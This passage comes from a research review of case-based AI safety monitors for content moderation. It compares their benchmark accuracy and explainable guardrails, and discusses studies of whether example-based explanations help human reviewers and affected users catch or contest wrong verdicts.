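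Conditions also favoured CaseLaw, because experts had already relabelled every affected post. Moderators on a live platform would have to search for the affected cases and might miss some. Recall of high-risk posts, which matter most, fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, a larger loss than the averages show.

Results from different teams are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues tested monitors on prompts from CoPro, a public safety dataset, and required them to classify each prompt as "safe" or as one of four kinds of harm. Class-RAG averaged about 85% on both precision and recall, while CaseLaw averaged 90%. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a perfect score for Class-RAG on CoPro, but they used a different measure and tested only whether it could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

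### What the library has to contain

Chen and colleagues measured Class-RAG by the area under its precision-recall curve. The monitor gives each prompt a probability of being unsafe, and the operator can choose the threshold above which prompts are blocked. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but raises more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a monitor that ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one.

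Class-RAG scored 1.000 on CoPro, the source of its training data. A language model of the same size, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without retrieval, also scored 1.000, so the stored cases gave no advantage there. On I2P++, an unfamiliar dataset, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 with its original library. Adding 1,691 cases to the library raised the score to 0.791 without retraining.

Chen and colleagues took the new cases from a set-aside part of the same dataset and from a second unfamiliar dataset. The result therefore shows what an operator can gain after collecting and labelling examples of a new kind of content, so it isn't evidence that the monitor can handle content missing from its library.

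They repeated the test on text distorted in eight ways, such as by adding spaces or typing errors. Enlarging the library raised the average score across the original and distorted versions from 0.235 to 0.677 (a table in the paper gives 0.912, which does not match the table's rows). The score with the enlarged library was lowest, at 0.318, when punctuation was inserted inside words.

The average score grew with the number of added cases:

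| Cases added to the original library | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 cases produced about 60% of the total gain. Chen and colleagues chose them by grouping similar prompts and keeping one from each group, so 212 randomly chosen cases might have helped less.

The monitor averaged 0.303 with no cases in the prompt, which is better than the 0.235 it averaged with cases from the original library. The same happened on the second unfamiliar dataset, where it scored 0.932 with no cases and 0.914 with the original ones. Poorly matched cases may therefore be worse than none, at least for a model trained to consult them.

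Lu and colleagues varied CaseLaw's library more systematically. Each row below the first changes one thing about a balanced library of 40,000 distinct cases.

| Library | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 balanced, distinct cases | 83.8% |
| 20,000 cases | 78.4% |
| 5,000 cases | 72.3% |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0% |
| most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3% |
| three-quarters of the cases near-duplicates | 69.5% |

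Imbalance in the stored cases harmed individual labels most. Recall for the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. This is a practical risk because most posts on most platforms are harmless, so an operator who stored every moderated post would build an imbalanced library.

Near-duplicates also do more harm than the loss of variety can explain. The library in the last row still contained 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it did worse than a library of 5,000 cases, probably because copies of one case can take up many of the 16 votes. An operator might therefore improve a monitor by deleting near-duplicates, although Lu and colleagues did not test that.

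### More voters, longer explanations

The number of cases that vote matters as well as the number in the library, and here accuracy conflicts with a short explanation. Lu and colleagues varied how many nearest cases CaseLaw retrieves:

| Cases retrieved | Recall, safe posts | Recall, unsafe posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 16 | 88% | 82% |
| 24 | 87% | 84% |

The table's figures for unsafe posts appear to be averages over the three levels of risk, so a high-risk post that the monitor labels mid-risk counts as missed. The table therefore does not show that 18% of unsafe posts pass as safe. When Lu and colleagues merged the three levels in a separate test with 16 cases, the monitor caught 94.9% of unsafe posts.

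Even so, cutting the number of retrieved cases to four, so that users could read them all, would lower recall by 12 points on safe posts and nine on unsafe ones. Lower recall on safe posts means more users have posts wrongly flagged, and those users are the most likely to need the explanation. With 16 cases, the monitor makes fewer mistakes, but the full explanation is up to four times as long.

Class-RAG shows a milder version of the conflict between accuracy and a short list of cases. Its average score on I2P++ was 0.632 with two cases in the prompt, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Wrapper boxes show almost no conflict, since they did about as well with one neighbour as with nine. This is probably because, unlike the other monitors, they use embeddings trained on the labels, so their neighbours agree more often and extra votes add less. If so, wrapper boxes can use a shorter list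 of cases, but those cases explain less than the other monitors' cases do.

### The October 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) provides evidence from outside the companies that build case-based monitors. It tests Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. In most tests, the model judged each post once alone and once with the five most similar past decisions, with the same question and possible answers both times.

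In the tasks with written rules, the model had to name the rule that a post broke or answer that it broke none, and the table gives the share of answers that were exactly right. For the other three tasks, the table gives a ranking score, which is the chance that the model rates a random harmful post above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Jev alone | Jev with cases | Laya alone | Laya with cases |
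|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit rules, six large communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit rules, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 78.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| Offensive posts (HateXplain) | 74.9% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 51.5% |
| Bluesky moderation decisions | 90.2% | 94.0% | 65.8% | 72.3% |

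Past decisions helped Jev on every row, most of all where it had to choose among 41 Facebook policies. Laya gained less on the written rules and got much worse on two of the datasets. Cases therefore don't reliably improve a monitor, so an operator has to test them with the particular model.

Jev with cases did not always beat simpler systems. Half the comments in the full Reddit test broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. Jev scored below that without cases and only slightly above it with them. On the tweets, when Jev had to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive", it was 73.5% accurate with cases and 74.4% without. Detoxify, an ordinary toxicity classifier that consults no cases, reached 81.0%. On HateXplain, Jev with cases was 66.1% accurate and Detoxify at most 59.5%.

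A higher score can again go with more missed violations. In one variant, Jev could choose only among the rules that the retrieved cases had broken. Its score on the full Reddit test rose to 58.3% because it cleared more of the comments that broke no rule, but it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, against 43.9% when it had cases and could choose from all the rules. An explanation from this variant would look consistent, since the cited cases would always include one that broke the chosen rule.

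In another variant, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of the Facebook policies with arbitrary codes and gave Jev no description of them, so the only clue to a code's meaning was the past posts labeled with it. Jev chose correctly 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the real names (50.9%), so it must have used the cases to connect posts with codes. This is stronger evidence of reliance on cases than an improvement in average accuracy, but it does not show which case led to any single verdict.

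### Monitors that explain in words

Some guardrails explain their decisions without stored cases, either by highlighting the words that supposedly made a prompt unsafe or by writing out reasons. Four such systems from 2026 show that these explanations need not reduce accuracy, but their developers tested faithfulness unevenly. None of the four papers compares its system with a monitor that decides by stored cases, so their scores do not show which kind is more accurate.

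| Monitor | Explanation | F1 | F1 of the closest comparison | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | highlighted words | 87.5% | 87.4%, same network without highlighting | masking the words |
| ARBITER | written arguments and key phrases | 87.1% | 83.9%, same model without reasoning | deleting the phrases |
| ConsisGuard | written reasons before the verdict | 81.6% | 80.8%, another guardrail that writes reasons | agreement of reasons and verdict |
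| REALGUARD | written reasons on request | 85.0% | 83.0%, same model trained only to give labels | ratings of acceptability |

Each row uses its own data, so only the two F1 scores within a row are comparable.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a small network that outputs a verdict on the whole prompt and a safe or unsafe label for each word. Adding the word labels did not reduce the largest version's accuracy on any of three datasets. On one of them, ToxicChat, a smaller version scored about eight points lower with the word labels than without them.

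To test faithfulness, they masked the words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe. On the first dataset, F1 fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked and to 37.8% with three. They conclude that the verdict relies on those words. But masking "kill" in a question about killing someone also makes the question less dangerous, so a good monitor's verdict should change regardless of which words it highlighted. A fairer test would also mask random words, or words picked by a different system, and compare the drops in F1.

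In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a language model, ARBITER, to write one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, weigh the two, and then give a verdict with the phrases that support it. This takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as giving a verdict alone.

The arguments themselves may not improve the verdicts. When Islam and colleagues trained the model to write both arguments in the standard way, F1 on the first dataset was 77.8%, compared with 83.9% for the model without reasoning. It rose to 87.1% only with a new training method that gives extra weight to the verdict, which they did not try on a model without reasoning. With the new method, a single line of reasoning scored 86.8%, almost as high as the two opposed arguments.

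The researchers deleted the supporting phrases from prompts and report that the model's decisions depend on them. This test has the same weakness as LEG's. Two people also read 200 of the model's written arguments and found that its weighing of the arguments agreed with its final verdict in only about 85% of cases. In the rest, a user would see reasoning that did not lead to the verdict. The model had a limit of 40 tokens for the weighing, so in some of these cases it may have stopped before reaching a conclusion.

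*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch, in which guardrails identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, or block a request after reasoning that it is harmless. Wang and colleagues trained their model on examples in which the reasons apply the written policy correctly and the verdict follows from them, and adjusted the model's internal activity to keep the two connected. They report fewer mismatches of both kinds. Agreement is useful, since a contradiction gives a reviewer an obvious warning. However, a model could still settle on its verdict first and then write reasons that agree with it. To rule that out, a tester would have to alter the reasons and see whether the verdict changed to match, much as the relabelling test does with cases.

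*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the explanation from the verdict. The guard reasons in internal numbers instead of words, and a second, smaller model turns those numbers and the conversation into a written explanation only when someone asks for one. The largest version takes 57 milliseconds to reach a verdict, while a guardrail of the same size that writes its reasons first takes 792 milliseconds.

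A language model rated 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and human raters agreed with its ratings about 95% of the time on a sample of 386. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish faithfulness. Explanations can be rated acceptable even when their writer has no information about how the guard decided. When Liu and colleagues trained another explanation writer that saw only the conversation, and not the guard's internal reasoning, the same model rated 83.8% of its explanations acceptable.

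## Do examples help reviewers catch a monitor's mistakes?

Examples have helped people catch an AI's mistakes in some experiments, but in others they made people more likely to accept its mistakes. They helped most when they showed that the AI had been wrong about similar cases. Most participants were volunteers or online workers doing tasks such as guessing incomes or naming birds, so the results are only a rough guide to how examples would work for a professional moderator.

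A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong verdict, which is overreliance, or by overturning a right one. An explanation that made reviewers suspicious of every verdict would reduce overreliance but lead them to overturn more right verdicts, so a good experiment measures both errors. It also records what reviewers would have decided on their own, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether a reviewer followed the AI's mistake or would have made it anyway.

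### Two experiments that disagree

The more encouraging results come from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one that built Class-RAG. The study had 26 participants, most of whom had worked with machine learning. Each either judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

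Everyone first judged 16 items alone. They then judged the same 16 again while thinking aloud, this time seeing an AI's prediction and an explanation for each. For eight items, the explanation estimated how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about six.

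| Task | Accuracy alone | With feature explanations | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People with examples were more accurate than either people working alone or the AI, which was right about 62.5% of the items. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions and just short of significant for incomes. It came from the items that the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people with examples did about as well as they had alone, while feature explanations made people less accurate.

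But Chen and colleagues never showed the AI's prediction without an explanation. People might have improved just as much with the prediction alone.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) included that comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants, who were students, other volunteers and online workers, used reference pictures to identify the birds in 12 photographs. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12.

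One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second group also saw which parts of the photograph had contributed to it, and a third saw the two training photographs that were most similar according to the AI. The fourth group saw the similar photographs with the important parts highlighted. None of the training photographs had labels.

| Explanation | Accuracy before and after | Adopted a right suggestion after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against a wrong suggestion |
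|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.7% → 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| highlighted parts | 61.4% → 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| two similar photographs | 58.1% → 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| both | 57.8% → 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The last column shows resistance to the AI's mistakes, which was lowest in the two groups that saw examples. Together, those groups kept their right answers less often than the group with no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 25 percentage points, so the effect could be small. The groups with examples also adopted right suggestions more often, but this difference is clear only when the comparison includes the group that saw highlighted parts.

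Examples therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The benefit when it was right and the harm when it was wrong nearly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by 7.3 points with similar photographs, compared with 7.2 points with no explanation.

In a second task, the participants guessed what the AI would suggest for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both example photographs showed the species it had suggested, people who saw the examples guessed that suggestion 34 points more often than people who saw only highlighted parts. So examples can show people what an AI has concluded without helping them notice that it is wrong. A reviewer who saw two earlier threats beside the Mill Street post would understand why the monitor had flagged it, and might therefore find the verdict more believable.

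Results from other studies are also mixed. Casolin and colleagues cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice. They also cite a clinical study by Du and colleagues that found no significant difference between examples and feature explanations in how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

### Showing the AI's mistakes on similar cases

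The two main experiments differ most clearly in what participants saw with the examples. Casolin and colleagues left out the labels and the AI's predictions so that the examples would not contain information that the highlighted photographs lacked. In the earlier experiment, participants could see whether the AI had been right about each example.

Chen and colleagues report enough detail to check how much this mattered. Participants made 78 decisions with examples in which the AI was wrong about the item. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives these totals:

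| The AI's record on the two examples | Decisions | Right when working alone | Right with the AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong about both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| wrong about one | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| right about both | 33 | 13 | 9 |

When the AI had been wrong about both examples, people improved on their own earlier answers. In the other 55 decisions, the number of right answers fell from 23 to 14. The overall result, that examples neither helped nor harmed when the AI was wrong, therefore combines two opposite effects. The harmful effect resembles what happened with the unlabelled bird photographs.

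The warning was also reliable, because the AI never got both examples wrong when it was right about the item itself. The numbers are small, each person made several decisions, and the researchers advise caution about their statistics. But what participants said aloud fits the pattern. Most of those who had already been right alone were eager to discredit the AI's prediction after seeing it fail on both examples, while one mistake out of two was not a strong enough signal.

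A participant who copied the true answers to the examples would have scored 63% on incomes and 60% on professions, well below the 71% that people reached. Some participants learned from the examples what to look for. One noticed that a biography and an example both mentioned a book club, and changed their guess from psychologist to teacher.

The operator of a safety monitor could give reviewers the same warning by showing both the moderators' label and the monitor's verdict for each stored case. For the Mill Street post, a reviewer might see that the monitor had also flagged two similar posts that moderators judged safe.

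This record would be useful only if the monitor had judged each stored case as if it were new. A neural network may reproduce the labels of its training cases almost perfectly, and would then seem to make almost no mistakes. A voting monitor would find the stored case as its own nearest neighbour and count its label. The operator would have to remove each case from the library before testing the monitor on it, or use cases that moderators labelled after the monitor was trained.

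### Which examples to show

An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of examples. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so the examples never showed participants the model's mistakes. They also always showed one example from the predicted class and one from another class, which may have made the examples less similar to the item.

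Close similarity also has risks. Morrison and colleagues, whose experiment was also about identifying birds, varied whether the explanations were correct. According to Casolin and colleagues' account of the results, experts were especially likely to accept a wrong suggestion from the AI when the examples correctly illustrated it. People were also misled by examples that did not match the AI's suggestion. Casolin and colleagues think participants may have used the examples to judge quickly whether to trust the AI, instead of comparing them with the bird.

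When a monitor that decides by nearest neighbours wrongly blocks a post, it does so because the post resembles unsafe cases. Those cases are also the ones most likely to make the mistake seem reasonable to a reviewer who sees them.

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tried showing more typical examples instead. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, so that people would have no expertise in the task. For each digit, they combined the training images into one typical image and identified the parts of the digit that mattered most to the network. They then picked the three training examples of the predicted digit that were closest to the typical image in those parts.

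If a network mistakes one digit for another, the examples of the wrong digit nearest to the image are often odd ones that resemble it. Typical examples make the mismatch easier to see. The typical examples chosen were farther from the image than its nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.9 against 4.9), but closer to the typical digit (4.1 against 5.6).

Ninety-eight people then judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong. One group saw typical examples and the other saw nearest neighbours.

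| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| Rating of wrong classifications (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People who saw typical examples were more suspicious of wrong classifications than people who saw other examples, but no more suspicious of right ones. They were also faster. Choosing typical examples was a modest improvement, but this is not evidence that examples are better than none, because every participant saw some.

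It is unclear whether typical examples would work as well in moderation. A digit has a typical shape and one right answer. The Mill Street post would look mild beside a typical threat such as "I'm going to burn your house down". That comparison would help the reviewer if the resident only wanted to deliver a petition, but it could lead the reviewer to release the post if it was a veiled threat. Typical cases may also not have contributed to the verdict, so showing them in place of the cases that did would make the explanation unfaithful.

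### Helpful examples and popular examples

An explanation can also show a case with the opposite label. In theory this helps a reviewer see where the boundary between the labels lies, but people do not seem to like it. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate explanations from a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. All the explanations included the most similar past case. Some added a table or a short text on how it resembled the new case, and some added the nearest case with the opposite outcome.

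Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for how good, convincing and trustworthy it was. They rated explanations with an opposite case about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on all three measures than those with a similarity table. They also found the single most similar case more convincing when it appeared without an opposite one. Explaining how the system had searched for the case made no difference.

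These ratings do not measure whether people caught mistakes. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, which affected the ratings, but Gates and colleagues did not ask participants to identify the wrong ones. They describe an older study by Doyle and colleagues (2006) that is more relevant. In that study, an opposite case made little difference overall but was useful when people thought the system's recommendation was incorrect, which is when a reviewer needs the most help.

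So an operator who chose a format by its ratings might remove the case a reviewer most needs. For the Mill Street post, that is the harmless request about the boiler.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were also poor predictors of their performance in the other experiments. Eleven of the 26 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues preferred feature explanations, but seven of those eleven did better with examples. Ford and Keane's two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness and trust, even though one group made fewer mistakes.

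### Expertise and the effort of checking

There are signs that expertise makes people more vulnerable to misleading explanations. In the bird experiment, the type of explanation made a difference only for participants who were at least as accurate as the AI before they saw its suggestions. In the income and profession tasks, by contrast, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples.

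Chen and colleagues suggest that beginners might benefit because they can notice that the AI was wrong about both examples, even if they know too little about the subject to judge whether a feature matters or whether two cases are truly alike. The evidence is thin because it includes only five beginners, and the differences among the skilled bird-watchers were statistically weak. Less skilled participants also gave fewer right answers initially, which makes it harder to measure how often they abandoned one.

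The effort of checking an explanation may matter as much as the reviewer's skill. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they may accept the AI's answer without checking.

In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI in an easy maze, but they did in harder ones, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, as did larger payments for right answers.

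None of the five studies used examples, but the argument also applies to examples. The Mill Street post is a single sentence. Reading four earlier posts and comparing each with it takes more work than reading the post itself, so a busy reviewer may skip them. Reviewers might be more willing to use examples when the item is long, such as an hour of video or the record of everything an AI agent did in a day, provided the stored cases come with short summaries. A warning that the monitor had misjudged the two nearest cases would take only a moment to read.

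### Professional moderators and hate speech

None of the experiments described here tested example-based explanations on professional moderators or safety reviewers. The closest, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), tested other kinds of explanation on 25 moderators at Snapchat, who judged whether posts broke the platform's policy. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the general rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with a structured explanation.

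A structured explanation marked the relevant words in the post and labeled their role. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for instance, it would mark the word for the targeted group and the words that made the comparison.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general rules saved no time. Most moderators said they looked at the general rules only when in doubt. With structured explanations, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster, 52% showed no clear change and 12% were slower. All the slower moderators had seen structured explanations in their first round, when the posts were still unfamiliar.

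Calabrese and colleagues also planted errors. A tenth of the posts followed the policy but came with an explanation of why they supposedly broke it, and another tenth broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on these posts. So there was no sign that explanations caused overreliance, but they did not help moderators catch mistakes either.

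In the bird experiment, by contrast, examples appeared to make people give up right answers. Professional moderators may be harder to mislead because they know the policy well. The difference may also come from the kind of explanation, since marked words direct attention to the post being judged, while examples direct it to other posts.

Examples would probably not save time in the same way. If a moderator took five seconds to read and compare each earlier post, four posts would add 20 seconds and more than double the time for a decision. The 16 cases that CaseLaw retrieves would add over a minute. An operator might show examples only for appeals or close votes, where avoiding a mistake matters more than saving a minute.

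There is even less evidence that prototypes help reviewers of hate speech, because the one planned comparison did not take place. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) intended to compare four kinds of explanation for models that detect replies to hateful comments, but they left their prototype network out of the user study. The network was right only about 52% of the time on a balanced set of comments, where guessing would score 50%. It also explained its predictions with prototypes from a different class than the one it had predicted.

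The network failed to train, so this result isn't evidence about how people use prototypes. Prototypes may still work on such text, since the Proto-Trex networks did much better on toxic comments. Chen and colleagues describe a more encouraging study, outside moderation, in which prototypes led to less overreliance than feature explanations. However, participants also had to rate how similar each prototype was to the item, and making that comparison may have helped them as much as the prototypes did.

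In Böck and colleagues' user study, participants guessed a model's verdict on five comments. Highlighted words made their guesses at least 12.9 percentage points more accurate. But the model had classified all five comments correctly, so participants had no mistakes to catch.

### Asking reviewers to decide by cases

The experiments so far used cases to explain a verdict an AI had already given. Reviewers could instead consult past cases to reach their own decision. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether this makes people's decisions agree more with a community's past judgements.

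The researchers recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments posted there. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts. All 60 had seen toxic content online, and the researchers divided them by whether they had also been its target. The correct answer for the Reddit comments was the community's recorded decision, and for the toxicity ratings it was the rating that people with the same experience had given.

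Some participants worked from written rules, while others saw 15 similar past cases and how each had been decided. Those who saw past cases marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable, then gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. The researchers calculated a second decision for each item directly from the participant's markings.

| How the participants decided | Result compared with written rules |
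|---|---|
| The marked precedents determined the decision | 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate in four of the five groups |
| The participants saw the cases but decided freely | no significant difference in those four groups |

The same people had looked at the same cases, so the improvement came from making the precedents binding. Seeing relevant cases alone did not bring people's own decisions closer to past judgements. The AmItheAsshole community was the exception. Binding precedents made no significant difference there, but free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts may explain its different results.

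Part of the benefit may have come from the retrieved cases rather than the participants' choices. Those cases included decisions from the same community, so simply following the majority decision among them might also have done well. Matching past decisions is an advantage only if those decisions were right.

The method does suggest that the operator of a voting monitor could ask reviewers which of the cited cases apply, rather than whether the verdict seems right, then remove the others and recount the votes. In the Mill Street example, a reviewer might decide that "Somebody ought to teach that letting agent a lesson" does not apply because it is about punishment, not a visit. This would leave one unsafe case and one safe one, which would give the reviewer a specific reason to examine the verdict more closely. But nobody in the study was checking an AI's verdict, so whether this procedure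 would catch more mistakes is an open question.

The reviewer might not have to read all 15 cases. In simulations with fewer cases, accuracy levelled off at three to five cases for some groups but was still rising at ten for the gaming community. Very short lists gave unpredictable results because one poorly matched case could decide the outcome.

### Simulated reviewers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether AI models could replace the participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) repeated five earlier studies of explanations with 14 models instead of people. One of the five was the 2023 experiment on incomes and professions. The models judged items without advice, with a feature explanation, and with two similar examples.

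They compared how people and models ranked the three conditions by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. On the income task, the 14 models averaged 0.67. Four matched the human order exactly, nine scored 0.5, and one scored between 0.5 and 1.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because with only three conditions a random order would score at least 0.5 half the time. The human order is also uncertain, since people scored nearly the same without advice (61.1%) and with feature explanations (60.6%). A model could score 0.5 by reversing those two conditions, which would hardly matter, or by doing better without advice than with examples, which would contradict the main finding.

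The profession task raised a more serious problem for moderation, because the models were already so accurate that explanations could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results and advise extra caution with text classification in general, which includes most moderation. As models improve, they are likely to become less like the human reviewers they stand in for, who get tired, hurry and miss things.

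Simulated reviewers could help researchers choose which formats to try first with real moderators, though Kenny and colleagues do not propose that simulations replace human testing. A useful experiment would compare showing moderators a monitor's verdict alone with showing them the verdict and its nearest cases. Some moderators would also see the monitor's past mistakes on those cases. The experiment would need enough wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed posts to measure both overreliance and needless reversals.

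## Can an affected user contest a verdict by arguing about its cases?

An affected user can contest some verdicts by arguing about the cited cases, but usually needs to see more than the cases' text and labels. This works best against a monitor that decides by a vote, because correcting a case can change the result. It works less well against a language model, whose verdict may not follow the labels of the cases in its prompt. European law gives many users the right to be given reasons and to complain, but does not require operators to show similar cases.

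### What it means to contest a verdict

Researchers disagree about how much contestability covers. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that the operator revoke a decision. "Revoke" here covers several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun. The information does not have to be an explanation. If the operator told the resident of Mill Street that the monitor's confidence was only 52%, the resident could use that figure to support a complaint, even though it doesn't explain the verdict.

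They also distinguish information good enough to trigger a review from information good enough to overturn the decision. Their definition requires only the lower standard, a serious possibility of error.

Broader definitions of contestability cover procedures and system design. Huang and Grote contrast theirs with one by Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability protects people from unjust or unaccountable decisions by ensuring that a human can intervene. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, include control over input data, requests to revise a decision, and audits. They interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, and distinguish individual from collective action and courts from other channels. A tenants' union, for example, could collect its members' blocked posts and challenge how the case library treats complaints about landlords,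 which no member could do from a single verdict.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, emphasizes institutions. People need an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that can correct the rules as well as the outcome. Four well-chosen posts could make the Mill Street verdict contestable under the narrow definition, but not under the broader ones if nobody with the power to restore the post ever read the complaint.

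Someone who contests a verdict thinks it was wrong, while someone who seeks what researchers call recourse accepts it and changes what they do to get a different one next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The safe post about the boiler offers the resident this kind of recourse, because it suggests that posts get through if they give a reason for the visit. But if the resident rewords their own post, the original stays blocked and they concede that it deserved to be.

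The information most useful for a complaint also differs from the information most useful as advice. Suppose the monitor would have allowed the post if the resident had written it in standard English instead of dialect. This would be insulting as advice, but it would be strong grounds for complaint because dialect should not affect the verdict. Huang and Grote similarly argue that in hiring, the features a decision must not depend on, such as race, are mostly ones that people cannot change.

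### Why explanations may not be enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual kinds of explanation cannot justify overturning a decision. Their examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams. The argument has five premises:

1. An operator should reverse a decision that is wrong by the operator's own standards. The decision may be wrong about the facts, as when a school fails a student who did not cheat. Or the available information may not have justified it, given how much risk of error the operator accepts.
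2. Common explanations show how a model's output changes when its input changes. They do not show which output is right.
3. To find a mistake, a person has to add an expectation about how decisions should work, such as that two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer.
4. If the explanation conflicts with that expectation, and the expectation is correct, the model has made a mistake somewhere close to the person's own case. But the mistake may concern the other case.
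5. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby reveals little about the decision in question.

They conclude that such a conflict is not enough to overturn the decision. They prove versions of the fourth premise for three kinds of explanation, which are counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Counterfactuals give a similar input that would have had a different result. LIME estimates how each feature influenced the result. Anchors find conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the result.

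Suppose the monitor blocks the Mill Street post but would allow "Someone should drop in on the landlord on Mill Street tonight". If the two sentences mean the same thing, one verdict is wrong, but perhaps the monitor should have blocked both.

The argument is weaker for stored cases, which Freiesleben and colleagues mention only in passing as an alternative to counterfactuals. With a counterfactual, both verdicts come from the model whose judgement is in doubt, whereas a stored case has a label that the operator stands behind, often from a human moderator. If the two posts are alike in every way that matters and the moderator was right, the new verdict must be wrong. The user still needs more than the cases themselves to establish either condition.

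The argument also concerns overturning a decision, not triggering a review, which requires less evidence. A mistake on a nearby case might be enough for a review. But if most models make such mistakes, a great many users would qualify for one, including those whose verdicts were right.

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. All three have counterparts in a monitor that decides by cases.

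**Wrong information about the person** is one ground for contesting a decision. A loan applicant might show that the lender used an outdated employment record and that the model gives a different answer with the correct one. In CaseLaw, the system writes a summary of each post, and a user can challenge that summary in the same way. If the summary of the Mill Street post reads "calls on others to intimidate a landlord", the resident can dispute it and ask for a rerun with a corrected summary. To do this, the resident needs to see the summary and be able to find out what the monitor would do with a different one.

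A user can contest a verdict with information that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce drafts and a version history. The resident might produce the petition and the messages in which neighbours arranged to deliver it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions are ideal, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the operator doesn't have a model for every kind of evidence, so a person has to judge what the user submits.

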